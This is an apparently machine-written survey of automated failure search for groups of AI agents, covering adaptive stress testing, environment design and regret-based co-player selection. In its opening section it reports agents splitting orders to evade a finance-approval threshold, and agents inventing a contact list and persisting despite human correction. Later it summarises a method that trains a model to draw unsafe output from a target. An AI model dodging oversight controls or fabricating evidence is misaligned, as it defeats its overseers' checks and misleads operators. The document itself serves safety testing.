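# Automated search for agent mixes and environments that make AI collectives fail

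## What is a collective failure, and why search for one?

In automated failure search, an algorithm rather than a person proposes the test cases for an AI system. The algorithm runs each case in simulation, scores the result and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Engineers have applied this method to aircraft collision-avoidance systems and to ships, and researchers have extended it to groups of AI agents that work together, compete or share resources. A test case for a group can specify who the members are as well as what happens to them. Such testing is worth doing because a group can fail even when each member passes its own tests, and because there are soon too many possible groups for any team to try by hand.

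The practical need is recent. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) heard from industry in mid-2026 that few organisations yet connect agents to one another by design. Most run several agents side by side, and coding tools start temporary worker agents for parallel sub-tasks. Much of the evidence on how groups fail therefore comes from simulation rather than deployment records.

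### The basic terms

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes what follows. In a language-model agent, the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Chess engines and self-driving cars run through similar loops. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. A language-model agent's policy depends on its instructions, tools and memory as well as the model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, treats an agent with a reworded prompt or one additional tool as a different agent for testing purposes.

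Many policies come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a learner acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The training procedure then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected total E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now if γ = 0.9, and about 90% if γ = 0.99. Game-playing and robotic agents often learn their whole policy this way, and developers also use reinforcement learning to improve planning and tool use in language models. A search algorithm can itself be a reinforcement learner, rewarded when the system under test, the *target*, fails.

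An *agent mix* specifies the models, roles, instructions and goals of the agents in a group, and how many agents of each kind there are. The *environment* is everything around the agents that a tester can set, such as the task, the resources, the rules and the starting state. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists settings that matter especially for groups: who can address whom, which outputs the others see and how soon, whether agents act in turn or at the same time, and which past exchanges they can retrieve. Whoever builds the system chooses these settings, so a tester can vary them too.

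A *simulator* runs a given mix in a given environment, step by step. When the agents are language models, the simulator runs the real agents in artificial surroundings. The *judge* is the rule, program or model that decides whether a run counts as a failure, and how bad it was. In some engineering work, one program does both jobs. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for example, uses a simulator that both advances the state of the system and reports whether a failure has occurred. With language-model agents, much of the evidence is text, and the judge may be a person or a second language model that reads the log.

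### When the group fails and its members do not

A *collective failure* is a bad outcome of a group's interaction that nobody can find by testing its members one at a time. Reid and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical retail company where one agent manages stock and another manages cash. The stock agent's target is to have products available when customers order, and the cash agent's target is to keep little money tied up in unsold goods. When the stock agent raises its orders, the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, so the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000. The stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and runs out of some goods while overstocking others. Splitting the orders would look like misconduct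 in a human buyer, but every earlier move is a sensible way to meet the target the company set.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real language models. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user with a surplus by day, a shortfall at night and a private battery. All four could draw on a shared reserve that, like a fishery, renews itself fastest when half full. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone, but it did not ask the agents to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate. Together they needed 11 kWh from the reserve each round, and the experimenters changed only how fast it renewed.

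When the reserve could replace 13.75 or 11 kWh per round, groups from all three model families kept it at or very near its most productive level. When it could replace only 10 kWh, the average shortfall below that level over 24 rounds was between 13% and 36%, depending on the family. At 9.17 kWh it was between 39% and 58%. Each request covered one user's need for one night, and the damage appears only in the level of the reserve over many rounds. The damage was avoidable, since a single policy for all four users, calculated by a planner under the same rules, kept the reserve at its productive level in every condition. The pattern is well supported for this set-up, with ten runs per condition and the same threshold in all three model families. However, the set-up is narrow, because the agents were identical copies that exchanged no messages and the reserve was stylised. The paper gives computing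 capacity as another shared resource where the same problem can arise.

Approving agents one at a time cannot, in general, guarantee that they are safe together, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. In their construction, agent α₁ only sends the number 1, and agent β₁ runs a dangerous program if it receives the number 1 and otherwise stops at once. Agents α₂ and β₂ do the same with the number 2. None of the four runs the program alone, and neither does the pair α₁ and β₂ or the pair α₂ and β₁, but the program runs when α₁ is paired with β₁. Any list of approved agents that allows both harmless pairs must contain all four agents, so it also allows the dangerous pair. These agents are artificial, and the proof doesn't show how often real agents combine in this way.

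The boundary between individual and collective failure is not always sharp. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe four agents that were organising an event in mid-2025 with a shared chat and file system. One of them, OpenAI's model o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The invention was an ordinary error that a test of o3 alone could reveal. The four-day search was the collective failure, because it required the other agents and the shared files.

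Reid and colleagues (2026) propose testing the assembled system over many rounds of interaction, in the configuration that its operators will deploy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when evaluators have judged each agent safe. The judge in such a test has to score the whole run, because when harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, there may be no decisive step to flag.

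### The five parts of a search

The engineering literature already has a formal description of such tests. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) sets out a system, an environment, a safety property that the system should have, and an adversary that introduces disturbances in order to violate the property. "Black-box" means that the tester can choose inputs and observe outputs but does not use the system's internal workings. The survey holds the system and the environment fixed, so that disturbances are the adversary's only means of influence. A search over AI collectives relaxes this restriction, because the membership of the group and the environment also become things to choose. Such a search has five parts:

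1. The *search space* is the set of agent mixes and environments that the algorithm is able to propose. The search cannot find a failure that lies outside it.
2. The simulator turns each proposal into a run.
3. The judge turns each run into a verdict or a score.
4. The algorithm uses the scores so far to propose the next trial.
5. The budget is the number of runs that the tester can afford.

Let x be one proposal, τ the record of a run with that proposal, and J(τ) the judge's score. The search looks for proposals with a high expected score, E[J(τ) | x]. Language-model agents can behave differently in runs that start from the same conditions, so one run gives only a noisy estimate of that expectation, and the tester must divide the budget between trying new proposals and repeating old ones. Most work on agents uses four families of algorithm to generate proposals: adaptive stress testing,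 unsupervised environment design, trained adversarial agents and quality-diversity search.

### Twenty agents and one compute budget

In a small hypothetical case, twenty agents share one compute budget, a fixed amount of processor time. Each agent is one of eight types, which differ in what they do when a request for compute is refused. One type retries at once, while the others wait, ask for less or give up. The tester chooses the mix of types, one of five group-wide reward schemes and one of ten environments, so even this case has many combinations to search. The budget collapses when at least 12 of the twenty agents are the type that retries at once. Their repeated requests use up capacity that would have served other work, so more requests are refused, which causes more retries. Tested alone, such an agent looks good, because capacity is plentiful and its occasional quick retry finishes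 the job sooner.

A mix is defined by how many agents it has of each type. We can represent it as a row of twenty marks, one for each agent, with seven dividers separating the eight types. The row has 27 positions, and each choice of seven positions for the dividers corresponds to exactly one mix, so there are C(27,7) = 888,030 mixes. The table shows how the total grows from there. All the counts are my own calculations.

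| What the tester varies | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Agent mix only | 888,030 |
| Mix and reward scheme (× 5) | 4,440,150 |
| Mix, reward scheme and environment (× 10) | 44,401,500 |
| The same, with ten repeats of each case | 444,015,000 |

At one minute per run, the last row would take more than 800 years to simulate sequentially. A thousand simulators in parallel would finish in under a year, so a well-funded tester could try every case in this toy problem, but small extensions would make that impractical. With sixteen types instead of eight, the number of mixes alone rises to about 3.2 billion. If agents' positions matter, for instance because only some agents can exchange messages, eight types allow 8²⁰ arrangements, or more than a billion billion. If the search also varies instructions written in ordinary language, there is no natural list of alternatives to count.

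These figures also cover only the starting conditions. Franco and Gershenson derive a bound on how long a tester may have to continue a single run to be certain of its outcome. An agent's context is the record of everything it has received so far. If each of n agents can be in N different contexts, a deterministic group may pass through as many as Nⁿ joint contexts before it must stop or repeat itself. Twenty agents with only ten contexts each have 10²⁰ joint contexts (own arithmetic).

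### What hand-written tests leave out

Testers who write cases by hand usually write a few dozen, all of them cases they can imagine. In the compute example, a natural choice is a balanced group with two or three agents of each type. No such group has close to twelve agents of one type, so every test passes. Of the 888,030 mixes, 6,435 (about 0.7%, own arithmetic) contain at least twelve agents that retry at once. The *coverage gap* is the difference between the situations a collective can meet and those in which someone has tested it.

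A more careful tester who ran eight uniform groups, one for each type, would find this collapse immediately. But they would not learn that the threshold is twelve, and they would miss any failure that needs two types together, such as the one with Franco and Gershenson's α₁ and β₁. A tester can also miss a failure by trying too few values of one environmental setting. In the energy experiment, someone who tried only the two faster renewal rates would have concluded that the agents share a reserve well.

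A search can cover more of the space, but the failures it reports may not be real. Simulations usually offer agents fewer tools than deployment does, in simpler scenarios and over shorter periods, and Reid and colleagues (2025) warn that behaviour may not carry over. They also note that language-model judges are fast and cheap but make errors, and they advise testers to check them against a sample labelled by humans. This check matters more in a search than in ordinary testing, because the algorithm moves towards high scores whether or not they are correct. To allow for the remaining doubt, they suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, so that a 2% rate with a factor of five becomes a planning figure of 10%. The factor reflects the tester's confidence in the simulation, so the planning figure is a precaution rather than a measurement.

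The other question is how many failures a search misses. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) separates falsification (finding any input that makes a system fail) from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A search can find a failure on its first run and still leave that probability unknown. A search that finds nothing is even less conclusive, because a rare failure may take a very large number of runs to appear under normal conditions.

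Any estimate of what remains also depends on how the tester weights the cases. The 0.7% figure counts each mix in the compute example once. An operator who always deploys fifteen agents of the type that retries immediately will see the budget collapse every time, while an operator who never deploys more than five will never see it.

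## How does adaptive stress testing find the likeliest path to a failure?

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. The tester supplies a model of how likely each event in the environment is, and the search uses this model to weight cases. These events, called *disturbances*, are anything that varies by chance and that the tester can set in simulation, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other drivers.

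Probability matters because a tester who controls the surroundings can nearly always force a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so it reveals little about the car under test. Sorting failures by probability ranks such cases below likelier failures.

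### The problem and its reward

Let s₀ be the state in which the simulation starts, aₜ the disturbance at step t, and E the set of states that count as failures. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, write the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) over a₀, …, aₜ, subject to sₜ ∈ E.

If the start is fixed and each disturbance depends only on the current state, P is the product p(a₀ | s₀) × … × p(aₜ | sₜ). No other path to failure is likelier than the solution, but the total probability of failure can be higher than the solution's because many other paths can each add a little.

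To use reinforcement learning, the tester turns the problem into a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The learner's action is a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the target respond and returns the next state. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones (γ = 1). The reward has three cases:

- While the run continues, the learner receives log p(aₜ | sₜ). This is 0 for a certain event and more negative for a rarer one. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total is the log-probability of the path.
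- If the run ends in failure, the learner receives a fixed reward, which Koren and colleagues set to 0.
- If the run reaches its time limit without a failure, the learner receives −α − βf(s). Here α is a large number and f(s) is an optional measure of how far the run was from failing, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian.

The term f(s) guides the search before it has found any failure. Without it, a run that nearly failed scores no better than one in which nothing happened.

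### A three-step example

Suppose a group of agents shares a compute service that, at each step, runs normally (probability 0.74), runs slowly (0.25) or drops out (0.01). A slow step adds one unit of unserved requests to the queue, and an outage adds three. The group fails when the queue reaches three, and a run lasts at most three steps. Let α = 100, and let βf(s) be 10 for each unit by which the queue falls short of three.

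| Disturbances | Probability | Sum of logs | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal, normal | 0.405 | −0.90 | −130 | −130.90 |
| Slow, slow, normal | 0.046 | −3.07 | −110 | −113.07 |
| Outage | 0.010 | −4.61 | 0 | −4.61 |
| Slow, slow, slow | 0.016 | −4.16 | 0 | −4.16 |

The outage causes a failure in one step, but three slow steps are about one and a half times as likely, so they are the likeliest path to failure. To find this path, the learner has to take a penalty of 1.39 at each of the first two steps, before anything has gone wrong. A rule that always chose the likeliest next disturbance would choose "normal" three times.

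The penalty for a run without failure must also be large enough. If it were only one point per missing unit, the quiet run would score −3.90, higher than both failures, and the learner would settle on runs without failures.

### Tree search and neural networks

Lee and colleagues solve the problem with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences by repeated simulation. At each node s that it already knows, the algorithm follows the disturbance a with the highest value of

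Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q is the average return after choosing a there, N counts visits, and c sets how strongly the algorithm favours branches it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new node, it finishes the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update Q along the path. Since quantities such as turn rates are continuous, a node could have endless branches. The algorithm therefore opens a new one only while the node has fewer than kN^0.85 of them. With k = 0.5, as in the aircraft study below, that allows about 25 branches after 100 visits.

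Lee and colleagues had the aircraft software only as a compiled program that did not expose its internal state. Their algorithm chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, instead of choosing the disturbance directly. The same seed always produces the same disturbance from the same state, so replaying a list of seeds returns the simulator to any earlier point and reproduces any failure. Testers of language-model agents can replay runs this way only if the seed also determines how every agent's text is sampled.

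A neural network can replace tree search by learning which disturbance to choose next. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, compared the two methods on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. Five starting conditions could vary, and halving each range gave 32 boxes. Tree search found collisions from the centres of 21 boxes, and networks trained separately for each box found them from 30. A single network trained on the whole range found them from only 25, but its most likely collision was more likely than any the separate networks found (total reward −98.9 against −125.5).

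That network reached all 32 boxes when Koren and Kochenderfer sampled several starting points in each box and kept the best result. The other solvers did not get extra attempts, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 32. But the sampling did find an even likelier collision (−91.7), which began away from the centres, where a tester with a coarse grid would have missed it.

### Collisions between two aircraft, and between three

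Lee and colleagues applied AST to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb, descend or hold. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Every aircraft carried the same system. The disturbances were manoeuvres that pilots make on their own initiative, with probabilities taken from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

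In encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting positions, using 2,000 simulated runs for each. Several near-collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so an instruction to climb reached a pilot who was by then the lower of the two. Others required sudden or very steep manoeuvres that real pilots rarely make. Random sampling with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

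With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions, using 1,000 runs for each. Some of these were collective failures, which tests of pairs cannot show because they need a third aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, through messages that settle which of the two climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below. In the collective failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, then got the same instruction and closed on one another without separating in height.

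Under the probability model, one such encounter was also much more likely than a near-collision in which the middle aircraft had traffic converging from above and below (a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ against 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶). The ACAS X developers already knew about the coordination problem, but the search found it even though the reward contained nothing about coordination.

The 18% and 25% are shares of starting positions that the experimenters chose because a near-collision was likely from there, so they are not accident rates. The two sets of positions came from different models. When the search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no failure was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

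### Failures that another system avoids

*Differential AST* searches for cases where a new system fails and the system it replaces does not. It runs two simulators side by side, one with each system, and feeds both the same seeds, so the disturbances match until the two systems act differently. The reward rises when the new system fails, falls when the old one fails, and includes the log-likelihood of both runs.

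Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for near-collisions that ACAS X allowed and TCAS avoided, and kept the ten best paths from each. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 contained such a near-collision, and they came from only 10 starting positions. The reverse search found 39 near-collisions that TCAS allowed and ACAS X avoided, from 22 starting positions. These counts are small, but they favor ACAS X, as do much larger random simulations, in which it reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

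The individual cases are more useful than the totals. ACAS X warns later than TCAS, which spares pilots unnecessary alerts, but in some encounters with very fast climbs or descents it left pilots too little time to respond. In one TCAS failure, the system reversed its instructions while the pilots were still reacting to the earlier ones, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near-collision.

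A differential search also addresses part of the objection about unavoidable failures, since a failure that the baseline avoids was avoidable. It resembles *regret*, which measures how much worse the target does than the best available policy, but it compares the target only with the baseline. An operator who replaces one model in a group of agents could use the same design, with the old group as the baseline.

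### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

A failure found in simulation may be an artefact of the simulator. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) addresses this by finding candidate failures in a less accurate simulator and trying to reproduce them in an accurate one. Its method, the *backward algorithm*, uses each candidate as a demonstration. The learner starts in the accurate simulator 10 steps before the end of the demonstration, when little more is needed to cause the failure. Each time it succeeds, the starting point moves 4 steps earlier, until the learner can produce the failure from the beginning. Random variation during training lets the learner depart from the demonstration, because the failure in the accurate simulator may be similar but not identical. If the starting point moves back five times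 in a row without the learner producing a failure, the algorithm rejects the candidate as spurious.

Koren and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with four artificial differences between the simulators. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Direct search, accurate steps | Backward algorithm, accurate steps | Backward algorithm with the cheap policy loaded | Cheap steps |
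|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter for tracking the pedestrian | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 100,000 |

The method cuts the number of accurate steps by up to 95%, in the perception case, but the paper's percentages leave out the steps run in the fast, less accurate simulator. In the case without the tracking filter, the method used 112,000 fast steps to avoid about 42,000 accurate ones. It reduces total computing time there only if a fast step takes less than about three-eighths as long as an accurate one (own arithmetic), which is easily true when the accurate simulator is an industrial one. In a fifth case, with NVIDIA's DriveSim, the algorithm found a failure in 4,060 accurate steps, which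 took 10 hours, after 265,450 steps in the fast simulator. That case had no direct search for comparison.

This partly answers the critic, because it removes failures that depend on the simpler simulator's shortcuts, but the accurate simulator has errors of its own. All five cases ended in a failure, so they don't show how often the rejection rule discards a real failure. Koren and colleagues also acknowledge that starting from failures found in the simpler simulator biases the search against failures that exist only in the accurate one. They consider this bias acceptable for finding an instructive failure, but say it could be a critical flaw when estimating the total probability of failure.

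For language-model agents, the simulator that takes less compute could be a group of small models, and the accurate one could be the group that the operator will deploy. Whether failures carry over between these groups would have to be tested separately from the driving results, because a small model may misbehave in ways that a large one doesn't.

### One path at a time

AST looks for a single path, and the most likely path may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. In the compute example, the most likely path is three slow steps in a row, with a probability of 1.6%. An outage can happen at any of the three steps and after any earlier disturbance, and those paths have a combined probability of 3.0%. A tester who looked only at the most likely path would fix the slowdowns first and leave the more common cause in place.

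Testers get some variety by restarting the search from many positions and keeping several paths from each. Lee and colleagues did this in their differential runs, though they still had to sort the failures into groups by hand. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), which does not use AST, rewarded variety directly by adding diversity to the goal of a search over inputs to language-model applications. With this change, the search found more types of failure on all five systems tested, but fewer failures in total.

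The standard reward also ignores how bad a failure is. Once a run ends in E, the search only tries to make the path likelier. Many collective failures, such as overuse of a shared reserve, come in degrees, so the tester has to choose a cut-off before the search starts. The search can then return a likely path that only just crosses that cut-off.

### Where the probabilities could come from for language-model agents

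Lee and colleagues could take their probabilities from a model built on a large amount of radar data. Language-model agents have no equivalent record, and the two main applications of AST to language models handle this differently.

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the target model itself as the probability model. It trains one language model to write text that leads the target to produce unsafe output, and rewards text that the target would have been likely to write. A separate safety classifier scores the target's output alone and also the two models' text together, because each part can be harmless while the combination is not. With an 8-billion-parameter target, the classifier marked 57% of the combined texts as unsafe, compared with 19% for the best alternative method, and the prompts were only slightly less natural than the output of an untuned model. These figures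 come from a single random seed. The targets had no safety training, so the rates do not describe a deployed assistant.

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) describes a search that doesn't account for probability. Language models drive a simulated car on a highway with other traffic. The search freezes one moment and changes what the model sees by removing sensor readings, adding noise, reordering details or changing the instructions, with 240 possible settings. It is rewarded for increasing undesirable behaviour, such as disagreement among five sampled decisions. Trees that covered only a quarter of the settings found about the same share of unstable ones as complete trees did, roughly 60% for a small Llama model and 20% for a Qwen model. But the search doesn't treat one missing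 sensor as more likely than three, so it finds settings the model is sensitive to rather than the likeliest failure. It also doesn't control the other cars, so it tests one agent's judgement rather than the group's behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest penalising rarer sensor failures and controlling the other agents as next steps.

Other recent tools also use tree search or an adaptive loop. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for recurring kinds of error in language models. *CART* (2026) turns fixed test prompts into starting points for further search. It warns that the share of tests spent on a risk does not estimate how common that risk is in the world. The same is true of any search without a probability model.

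Groups of agents may be easier to model than single assistants in one respect. Much of what an agent in a group receives is text from other language models, and a model assigns a probability to everything it writes. If the tester can read those probabilities, they give p(aₜ | sₜ) for each message. This extends Hardy and colleagues' idea, but the probabilities are unavailable for many hosted models, and the probability of an exact wording is a poor measure of how likely its content is. A message of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with probability one half, has a total probability below 10⁻⁶⁰, although the sender might convey the same point nearly every time. Hardy and colleagues divide by length, which makes long and short texts comparable, but the total reward is then no longer the log-probability of the path.

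Besides messages, the disturbances include tool failures, slow services and unusual user requests. Their frequencies would have to come from deployment logs, which are still scarce for connected agents. Lee and colleagues set the number of aircraft by hand, simulating two and then three. A search that chose the agent mix by its likelihood would likewise need a record of which mixes operators run.

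## How can environments and co-players be chosen to expose an agent's weaknesses?

When nobody knows how likely each disturbance is, a tester can instead rank situations by how much better the target could have done in them. Most *unsupervised environment design* (UED) uses this idea. Researchers developed UED as a training method in which an algorithm called the *teacher* picks environments and an agent called the *student* learns in them by reinforcement learning. Testers can use it too, because a good teacher keeps finding situations that the student handles badly.

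The environment has free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and one setting θ of these parameters is a *level*. The teacher picks levels that maximise some quantity, while the student adjusts its policy π to earn as much reward as it can. The simplest teacher picks levels at random, which is called *domain randomisation*. Many recent teachers maximise regret:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ).

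Here U(π, θ) is the total discounted reward that π can expect in level θ, and π* is the best policy for that level.

### Why not pick the lowest score?

A teacher could pick the levels where the student scores lowest. Suppose a group of agents sends 100 requests to a shared compute service, and the group's score is the number that succeed.

| Level | Best possible score | Group's score | Regret |
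|---|---|---|---|
| Service is offline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Service is slow | 90 | 50 | 40 |

A teacher that minimises the score picks the offline service, where every group gets zero, so we learn nothing about this group in particular. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) note in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that worst-case training tends to pick impossible levels for this reason. A teacher that maximises regret picks the slow service, where better coordination would have saved 40 requests. Maximising regret also rules out levels that are too easy, because the group already does about as well there as any other could. Adaptive stress testing ranks unavoidable crashes low only if they are improbable, whereas their regret is zero however probable they are.

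Regret also comes with a guarantee if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the teacher nor the student can do better by changing its own choice alone. At that point, the student's policy minimizes the largest regret over all levels, written min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ). If some policy can solve every solvable level, the student's policy will also solve them all. However, Beukman and colleagues point out that training may never reach an equilibrium.

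### Three stand-ins for the best policy

The formula requires π*, which is unknown in complex environments. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier methods for avoiding this problem and adds its own.

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second agent in the same levels as the student and estimates regret as the second agent's return minus the student's. The teacher that designs the levels is rewarded for this regret, so it gets no reward for an impossible level, where both agents fail. The teacher also learns by reinforcement, and it is hard to train because its rewards are rare and arrive long after the design choices that led to them.

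*Prioritised level replay* (PLR) does without a trained teacher. It generates random levels, runs the student in them, keeps the highest-scoring ones in a store called a buffer, and trains the student on levels from the buffer. The score relies on the student's value function V, a prediction of the reward still to come, which many reinforcement learners train alongside the policy. One common score is the *positive value loss* (PVL):

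PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0), with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ).

Each δₖ is the prediction error at one step, T is the length of the run, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the reward the student earned from step t onwards minus the reward it predicted at step t. PVL is then the average amount by which the run went better than predicted. Another common score, *maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC), is the average of R_max − V(sₜ), where R_max is the highest return the student has achieved in that level.

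ACCEL, by Parker-Holder and colleagues, works like PLR but also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels. In their maze experiment, it started with empty rooms, then added or removed blocks and moved the goal. After 20,000 training updates (about 350 million steps), the researchers tested the agents on mazes designed by people. The average solved rate over the middle half of the results was close to 100% for ACCEL and less than 80% for PLR, the next best method.

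Editing is attractive when the search space is too large for random sampling, as it usually is with agent mixes. It assumes that regret changes smoothly, so that a level close to a high-regret one probably has high regret too. The compute example from earlier fits this assumption reasonably well, because a mix with thirteen agents that retry at once fails much like a mix with twelve. The assumption does not hold in Franco and Gershenson's construction, where replacing either agent in the dangerous pair α₁ and β₁ removes the failure completely. An editing search that tests the neighbouring pairs therefore gets no sign that a failure is nearby.

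### Choosing the environment and the co-player together

In these methods the teacher chooses only the environment, but a level's difficulty also depends on the other agents in it. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan et al., 2023) gives the example of a game in which agents can hide behind blocks. The hardest level may be an empty arena against an opponent that attacks head-on, but a maze of corridors against a defensive one. *MAESTRO* therefore defines regret for each pair of a level θ and a co-player with policy π′, as the return of the best response to π′ in θ minus the student's return against π′ in θ.

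Their illustrative table gives the student's regret against three co-players in four environments.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Co-player B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Co-player C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chooses the environment and co-player separately, taking the one with the highest average regret in each case, picks θ₃ and C, which together give a regret of 0.4. A teacher that compares all twelve pairs picks θ₁ and A, which give a regret of 0.6. The first teacher misses this pair because θ₁ is tied for the lowest average among the environments and A is tied for the lowest among the co-players.

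The same thing can happen to someone who tests a collective by changing one factor at a time. A tester who keeps the environment at θ₃ and swaps the co-players sees 0.4 three times and concludes that the choice of co-player doesn't matter. The worst agent mix can depend on the environment, so a search has to propose the two together. The number of cases is then the product of the two lists' lengths rather than their sum.

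MAESTRO searches for high-regret pairs of co-player and level without trying every pair. At intervals during training, it adds a frozen copy of the student to a population of co-players. Each co-player has its own buffer of up to 1,000 levels on which the student's estimated regret against that co-player was high. If the copies kept learning, these estimates would go out of date. The algorithm usually picks the co-player whose buffer holds the highest-regret level, but every co-player has a small chance of being picked. With ten co-players and the published settings, the top one gets 91% of the episodes and the others 1% each (own arithmetic). Half the time, the student trains on a level from the chosen co-player's buffer. The rest of the time, the algorithm scores a new random level without training on it.

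Samvelyan and colleagues tested this in two competitive two-player games. In LaserTag, agents on a grid see only the 5 × 5 squares in front of them and try to tag each other. In MultiCarRacing, two cars race one lap and can push or block each other. The six baselines combined two ways of choosing levels (domain randomisation and PLR) with three ways of choosing opponents from current or past versions of the student. They trained ten agents per method for LaserTag and five for racing, then matched agents from different methods against one another on 13 LaserTag levels designed by people and 21 Formula 1 tracks, none of which the agents had trained on. They ran 6,500 LaserTag episodes and 2,625 races for each pair of methods.

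MAESTRO's agents outperformed all six baselines in both games. Averaged over four LaserTag levels and three tracks, they also beat specialists trained only on the target level for the same number of updates. Choosing co-players at random, or by how often they beat the student, gave worse results than choosing them by regret. The experimenters also estimated the final student's regret against every co-player in 16 random environments per game. As in the illustrative table, the co-player and the environment with the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret.

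These results support joint search, but they come from games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Players in such games have no shared outcome, so the search finds weaknesses in one agent rather than collective failures. The co-players are also earlier versions of the student, so the search can miss weaknesses that only a very different opponent would exploit. Samvelyan and colleagues leave cooperative games and larger groups to future work, and a later method, ROTATE, uses regret to choose teammates. Regret for a whole group would compare its joint outcome with that of the best possible group in the same environment.

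### Do the scores measure regret?

These methods depend on the regret estimates. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether PVL and MaxMC pick out the levels they should. They compared the scores with *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate in a level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the student succeeds half of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

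The main test used a simulated robot that has to reach a goal through obstacles, using distance readings from a laser scanner. A trained policy was run on random levels, 2,500 were selected with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each score was computed for every level. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered often ranked alongside useful ones.

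They also looked at the levels the methods stored during training, averaged over three runs.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR's buffer, with PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR's buffer, with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL's buffer, with PVL | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL's buffer, with MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
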